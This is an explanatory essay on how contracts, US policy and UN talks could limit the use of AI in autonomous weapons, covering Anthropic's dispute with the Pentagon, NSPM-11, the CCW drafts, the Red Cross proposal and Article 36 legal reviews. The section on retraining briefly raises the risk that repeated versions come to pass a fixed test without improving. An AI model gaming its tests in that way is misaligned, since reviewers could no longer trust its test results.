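The Pentagon also held that it needed no outside limit because it already had its own. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had said publicly it had no intention of removing people from targeting decisions. But its directive on autonomy does not require a person to make those decisions. The directive is also policy, not law, so an "any lawful use" clause would not in itself hold the Pentagon to it. The Congressional Research Service noted in April that Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or their reliability. The clause would therefore allow autonomous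 weapons that three senior officials had approved, those that had received a waiver, and any that a rewritten directive permitted.

If the Pentagon had no plans for such weapons, it would have given up little by accepting the exclusion. It could answer that nobody can foresee the next war, and that if it granted one supplier an exception, every other supplier would want one. The public evidence fits both explanations. As of April the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other frontier model, inside an autonomous weapon, so the exclusion may have forbidden something that nobody was about to do. But the Pentagon was prepared to lose a model that Hegseth credited with "exquisite capabilities", so it must have valued either the option or the principle highly.

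### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised these concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic, and xAI also reached one. The January order covers every contract for AI services, so new agreements should include the "any lawful use" clause.

OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He was writing about a rival on the day his own company lost its place, so his remark is weak evidence of how well the safety layer works.

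A company can announce that it forbids autonomous weapons and still sign a contract that allows them. The effect depends on the type of term:

| Type of term | Would it keep the supplier's model out of an autonomous weapon that US officials had approved? | How the limit could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | No | There is no limit beyond the law |
| Any lawful use, with a promise to follow existing law and Pentagon policy | No | Congress changes the law, or the Pentagon rewrites its policy |
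| A flat exclusion, such as Anthropic's | Yes, if the weapon fits the contract's definition | The parties renegotiate, or the Pentagon changes supplier |
| A model trained to refuse, or a filter that blocks such requests | Yes, as long as it works | The supplier removes it, or the Pentagon changes supplier |

The second type is the easiest to mistake for a real limit. Suppose a contract forbids using a model in autonomous weapons "where law or department policy requires human control". The ban would cover almost nothing, because neither law nor department policy requires a person to approve each attack, yet a press release could fairly describe it as a ban with conditions. Anthropic made a similar complaint about the Pentagon's last offer, telling Fortune that the new wording came with "legalese" that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will.

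The companies' full contracts do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't be sure which type each company signed. Hegseth's insistence on the clause suggests that any extra promises either restate existing rules or rely on technical measures. Some of the companies' own staff wanted stronger commitments, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

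### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

On 5 June, Trump's national security memorandum NSPM-11 extended the Pentagon's position to the other national security agencies. Breaking Defense reported that the memorandum orders "termination for default or for convenience" of contracts with companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI. In a termination for convenience, the government ends the contract without blaming the supplier and normally pays for work already done. In a termination for default, the government treats the supplier as having broken the contract, and the supplier can be liable for the cost of a replacement.

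The power applies to suppliers that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. One restriction, openly negotiated and then observed, might not amount to a pattern. But the agency that wants the restriction removed also decides whether a pattern exists, and few companies would want to challenge that decision in court.

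Carahsoft, which resells software to the government, lists further terms in its summary. Terminations extend to subcontractors, so a company can't avoid them by selling through a larger firm. Agencies can get waivers of up to a year for mission-critical needs. Contracts must also guarantee that no vendor can disable or alter a fielded system without federal approval. This last requirement is reasonable, since an army should not depend on software that a company can switch off, but it could delay a supplier in fixing a dangerous fault.

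The Council on Foreign Relations notes that observers largely see the termination rule as a response to the Anthropic dispute. The memorandum still allows a waiver for Claude Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that the National Security Agency was already using.

### Whether a contract can limit autonomy

The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude in its most sensitive work. Its technology chief said that by 10 September it had moved 90% of its classified AI workload away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The rest was due to follow within weeks, Vincent (2026) reported the next day in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. If the Pentagon had wanted a frontier model for an autonomous weapon, Anthropic's exclusion could have delayed it by roughly seven months. Palantir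 had similarly replaced Google on Project Maven.

Refusal would have a lasting effect only if every capable supplier refused. If each of the four companies with 2025 contracts had an even chance of insisting on an exclusion, and they decided independently, there would be about a 6% chance that all four would insist. The measures against Anthropic reduce those odds. Henderson warned that the company's replacement would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. The memorandum also encourages agencies to adapt open-source models, which they can run on their own computers, often without negotiating terms with the developer.

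A supplier has more leverage when its model is clearly better than the alternatives, as the waiver for Mythos suggests. But the government wanted Mythos largely for cybersecurity, where Anthropic was willing to help, so the waiver doesn't show that officials would accept a limit on use in weapons to get a better model. Waivers are also capped at a year, so the supplier would have to keep its model better than the alternatives to keep its leverage.

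The exclusion was also hard to enforce, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and would have had to learn of a breach from the press, a contractor or a whistleblower. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but Michael still cited the question as a reason to doubt the company. A supplier can do little to enforce an exclusion if asking how its product is used puts its contract at risk.

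The exclusion also never applied to the target recognisers that munition manufacturers train themselves.

The refusal may have influenced Congress more than the Pentagon. Some lawmakers responded by calling for legal rules on the department's use of AI and autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service lists options such as writing the directive's requirements into law or withholding money for particular uses. If Congress prohibited a type of autonomous weapon, using AI in it would no longer be a "lawful use", so the clause that Anthropic rejected would not permit it in any supplier's contract.

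## The United Nations draft on limits to autonomous weapons

Unlike an act of Congress, which would bind only the United States, a treaty could bind every country that joined it. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. It has no exception for accurate lasers, so such a laser would be unlawful however well it performed in tests.

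The talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced a rule of that kind. In November 2026 the convention's members agreed to two more years of drafting but did not decide whether the result will be binding.

### How the talks reached a draft

CCW members decide by consensus, so a few countries can block a treaty. After three informal meetings of experts, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). In 2023 they asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The last phrase made it easier for opponents of a treaty to take part, because it allowed the instrument to be a set of voluntary guidelines.

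The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024 and kept revising it during the talks. By September 2025, 42 countries considered this "rolling text" a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote, called for further talks on autonomous weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, but its resolutions do not bind countries.

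### What the rolling text would limit

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if an operator set the type of target beforehand. The definition includes a munition that circles over a district looking for tanks, but probably not one that an operator sends at a tank he has marked.

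The draft prohibits autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the law of war. It also prohibits using an autonomous weapon to attack civilians, or when its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as that law requires. The law of war already forbids all of this, so these prohibitions would place no new limits on an army that intended to obey it.

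The more specific limits are in a list of things that countries "should" do:

| Subject | What the December 2025 draft recommends | What it leaves to each country |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Limit the types of target and attack only "military objects" | Which types |
| Duration | Restrict how long the weapon operates by itself | How many minutes or hours |
| Area | Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter | How large the perimeter is |
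| Number of attacks | Restrict how many it can make by itself | How many |
| Human control | Keep a responsible chain of command, and make sure that people can switch the weapon off in time or that it disables itself | Whether anyone watches the weapon during its search |
| Changes to the mission | Prevent the weapon from changing its mission significantly without a person, including by learning in action | What counts as significant |
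| Testing | Test and evaluate the weapon, including in realistic simulations | What result is good enough |

This list covers nearly everything that determines a weapon's degree of autonomy but sets no numerical limits. A six-hour search over three districts could comply if commanders could anticipate and control its effects. Good test results would help them show that they could, so the limits on time and area could loosen as the recogniser improved.

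### What countries removed in September 2026

The group finished its report on the night of 4 September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries agreed to it.

The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components "operating together" that can find and attack a target with fatal results, without intervention by its operator. The reference to fatal results reflects a long dispute. Countries including China, Russia, Ukraine and the United States had wanted to keep the word "lethal", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Because the definition depends on what the system can do, an anti-tank munition would count even if it sometimes destroyed empty vehicles.

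Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari explains that this would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording is looser. In a military network, one sensor may find a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it, and any of several launchers may attack. Sari points out that the combination that forms the weapon may change with the circumstances, so it may not be identifiable in advance. The definition might therefore cover targeting software such as Maven, but only as part of a network that could attack without a person's approval.

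Russia, the United States and some other countries insisted on late changes to the draft. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability or ethical considerations. It also drops references to design and development, and refers to the law of war instead of all international law. The narrower legal reference could matter for police use, which human rights law governs.

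*美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. In a closed meeting on the final day, the United States and Russia each had about ten lawyers working on the text, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. The Post noted that the current US directive contains several provisions similar to those removed from the text. The United States was therefore unwilling to accept internationally some of what its own policy required, although that policy was under revision.

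According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Post reported that the United States and Russia also got negotiators to drop a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. If this meant reviewing every target before an attack, it would have been by far the strongest limit in the text, because the weapon could not have chosen its targets alone. It may have meant something weaker, since the December draft only called for a person to assess the legal obligations, which a commander could do before launch.

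The report still requires human control and judgment, and specifies how countries should exercise them, according to in den Bosch's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Neither Human Rights Watch nor the press summaries list the limits on duration and area among the deletions, so those limits probably survive in some form. How much the report requires is already in dispute. Turkey stated for the record that "control" and "human judgment" create no legal standard beyond existing law, and do not mean constant direct control of a weapon, according to another United Nations transcript.

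### The review conference

The report went to the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which is held about every five years. Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 countries in favour of negotiations, 70 of them CCW members. During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol.

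The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, because the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed it. JURIST reports that the expert group will instead draft an "international instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and that members will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted that members had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty.

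The Swiss have a point, since the group must now draft an instrument rather than just elements of one. But the countries that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 can block one again in 2028. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines did. That would avoid the consensus rule, but the United States and Russia never joined the mine treaty and would probably stay out of this one too.

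### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed stricter rules since 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and all that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only certain types of target, for a limited time, in a limited area with no civilians, and under the supervision of someone who can step in.

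The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written before the September session, accepted the draft as a basis for negotiations but proposed two additions. The first would ban weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The second would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Earlier versions of the rolling text contained such a restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not.

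The ICRC explains the restriction with the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to normal service. The bus is a lawful target only while the army is using it. Even perfect image recognition would not reveal who was on board, so the restriction prevents a mistake that better recognition could not. A tank, by contrast, remains a military object regardless of how it has recently been used.

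Whether a limit still applies to a weapon that tests perfectly depends on how it is written:

| Proposed limit | Would excellent test results remove it? |
|---|---|
| No unpredictable weapons | Yes, for the conditions that the tests cover |
| No weapons that target people | No |
| Only targets that are military by nature | No |
| A fixed maximum time and area | No |
| Whatever time and area keep the effects predictable | Partly, because better evidence supports a longer or wider search |
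| No use where civilians are present | No, although commanders need good information about the place |
| Supervision by someone who can step in | No, although tests can show whether the radio link and off switch work |

A limit that applies regardless of a weapon's performance may still be justified by reasons that depend on performance. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, for instance by killing soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. A weapon that was much better at recognising such soldiers would weaken that argument. But the ICRC also fears that police forces would adopt autonomous weapons and that criminals and armed groups would acquire them, and greater reliability would not reduce those dangers.

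Fixed limits on time and area also reduce the risk of mistaken attacks even if the tests were wrong. Suppose that one civilian vehicle an hour enters each square kilometre, and that a munition detects them all and mistakes one in 1,000 for a tank. In twenty minutes over five square kilometres, it would meet fewer than two civilian vehicles on average and have about a 0.2% chance of attacking one. In six hours over 300 square kilometres, it would meet 1,800 and, unless it found a tank first, have about an 83% chance of attacking one. If the true error rate were ten times higher than in the tests, the chance of a mistaken attack would be 1.7% in the short search, while the long search would almost certainly end in one.

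However, any fixed limit would be somewhat arbitrary. Twenty minutes may be too long beside a busy road and needlessly short over an empty sea. A treaty could set different maximum times and areas for different surroundings, but negotiators could not agree on the word "reliable" and would find it difficult to agree on these numbers.

### Legal reviews under Article 36

Countries that oppose new limits often point to the legal review of new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires every party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 countries have joined the protocol, including Britain and Russia. The United States has not, but its own policy requires similar reviews.

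Each country reviews its own weapons, including those it buys. Military lawyers usually do the reviews, and the protocol does not require them to publish their conclusions. They ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, as one does blinding lasers, and whether it would cause unnecessary suffering. They also ask whether users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. If it would be lawful only in some circumstances, they can recommend conditions on its use, such as keeping it out of towns.

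An afternoon on a firing range is enough to show whether users can direct a rifle at a target. The same judgement about a weapon with a learned recogniser depends mainly on test results, and the law sets no maximum error rate. Suppose testers report with 95% confidence that a munition mistakes fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks in daylight over farmland. Lawyers then have to decide whether 1% is low enough, and their approval should cover only those conditions.

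Autonomy also moves some of the commander's work into the review. Before an ordinary air strike, a commander weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. A munition that searches for an hour attacks long after the commander last looked at the area, so reviewers must assess whether its limits on time, place and targets would keep the commander's judgment valid until the attack.

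Retraining makes these reviews much harder. Suppose lawyers approved a recogniser after 3,000 trials without a mistaken attack, which put its error rate below about 0.1%. If the army retrained it every two weeks and wanted equally good evidence for each version, testers would have to run 214 trials a day. The December 2025 draft asks for a new review only if a change has "a significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its expected effects. But finding out whether retraining had such an impact requires testing the new version.

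Lawyers could approve a range of updates in advance. Engineers could then retrain the recogniser as long as the types of target and the area stayed the same and each version passed a standard test. A change outside that range would need a new review. This would be practical, but testers would need to replace some of the test images regularly. Otherwise, after twenty versions, the engineers might have learned, even unintentionally, how to pass that particular test. Like the X-62A's safeguards, a separate timer that switches the munition off after twenty minutes would need no new check when the learned software changes.

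The new definition could also enlarge the task of legal review. Sari warns in EJIL: Talk! that sensors and analysis software might need an Article 36 review merely because they could feed information to an autonomous weapon, and he doubts that negotiators clearly intended this. The change would at least make lawyers examine software that now tends to escape review, although they might struggle to say which version of a constantly changing network they had approved.

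### The case for relying on existing law

The United States and Russia both oppose new binding rules, but their positions differ. At the review conference, the United States favoured voluntary norms. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions, that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce harm, and that each country should decide how to exercise human control.

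Opponents of banning whole categories of autonomous weapons point out that the law of war already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks with any weapon. They argue that good testing and legal review can show whether a particular autonomous weapon is able to comply. If it can, they say, banning its whole category would gain nothing and could force armies to use something worse. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, the United States argued that autonomy could protect civilians, for example through munitions that disable themselves and more accurate target selection.

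This is a serious argument. Suppose an army has to stop lorries that carry shells through a village, and that artillery kills two villagers for every lorry it destroys. An autonomous munition attacks the wrong vehicle once in 50 attacks, and kills two people when it does. Over 100 attacks, artillery would kill 200 villagers and the munition four. The Red Cross restriction would forbid the munition from choosing the lorries as targets, since they are military objectives only because of how they are used.

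However, the comparison leaves out another option that the restriction would allow. An operator could mark each lorry and send the same munition at it. The restriction would lead to more deaths only if jamming, speed or a shortage of operators made this impossible, and if the army would then fire the artillery instead of letting the lorries through. This could happen fairly often in Ukraine because there is so much jamming, but the problem is narrower than the argument implies.

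Relying on existing law also means trusting each country to test and review its own weapons honestly, usually in secret. The call for good testing is less persuasive because the United States and Russia insisted on removing "predictable" and "reliable" from the text. If existing law already implies both, as they could reply, it is hard to see what harm the words would have done.

### One munition that passes every test

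Suppose that a loitering munition completes 30,000 realistic, independent trials without a mistaken attack. Testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1 in 10,000 in those conditions. The trials include towns, civilian traffic, camouflage and surrendering soldiers, and the lawyers find that it can comply with the law of war. The two approaches would treat its possible uses as follows:

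| Use | Existing law, with good testing and review | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks in empty open country, for 20 minutes, with an operator who can call it off | Allowed | Allowed |
| The same search without a radio link | Allowed if commanders can anticipate and limit the effects | Probably barred, because nobody could step in |
| Tanks in an inhabited town, for six hours | Allowed if commanders take precautions and do not expect excessive civilian harm | Barred |
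| Civilian lorries that the enemy uses to carry shells | Allowed if the munition can tell which lorries are carrying them | Barred |
| Enemy soldiers | Allowed if the munition spares the wounded and those who surrender | Barred |

On the search without a link, the December 2025 draft is closer to existing law, because it would accept a munition that disables itself instead of requiring one that a person can switch off. The report adopted in September apparently contains neither the ban on targeting people nor the rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, so it would not by itself bar the last two uses.

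Existing law and the Red Cross proposal would both keep the munition out of service if it had failed its tests badly. They also give the same result for the short, supervised search for tanks, but different results for the other four uses, and more trials would not remove that difference. Under existing law, each of those four uses depends on evidence about what the munition will do, so a better recogniser can make more of them lawful. Even after three million perfect trials, the Red Cross proposal would still require a person to choose the lorry or the soldier.
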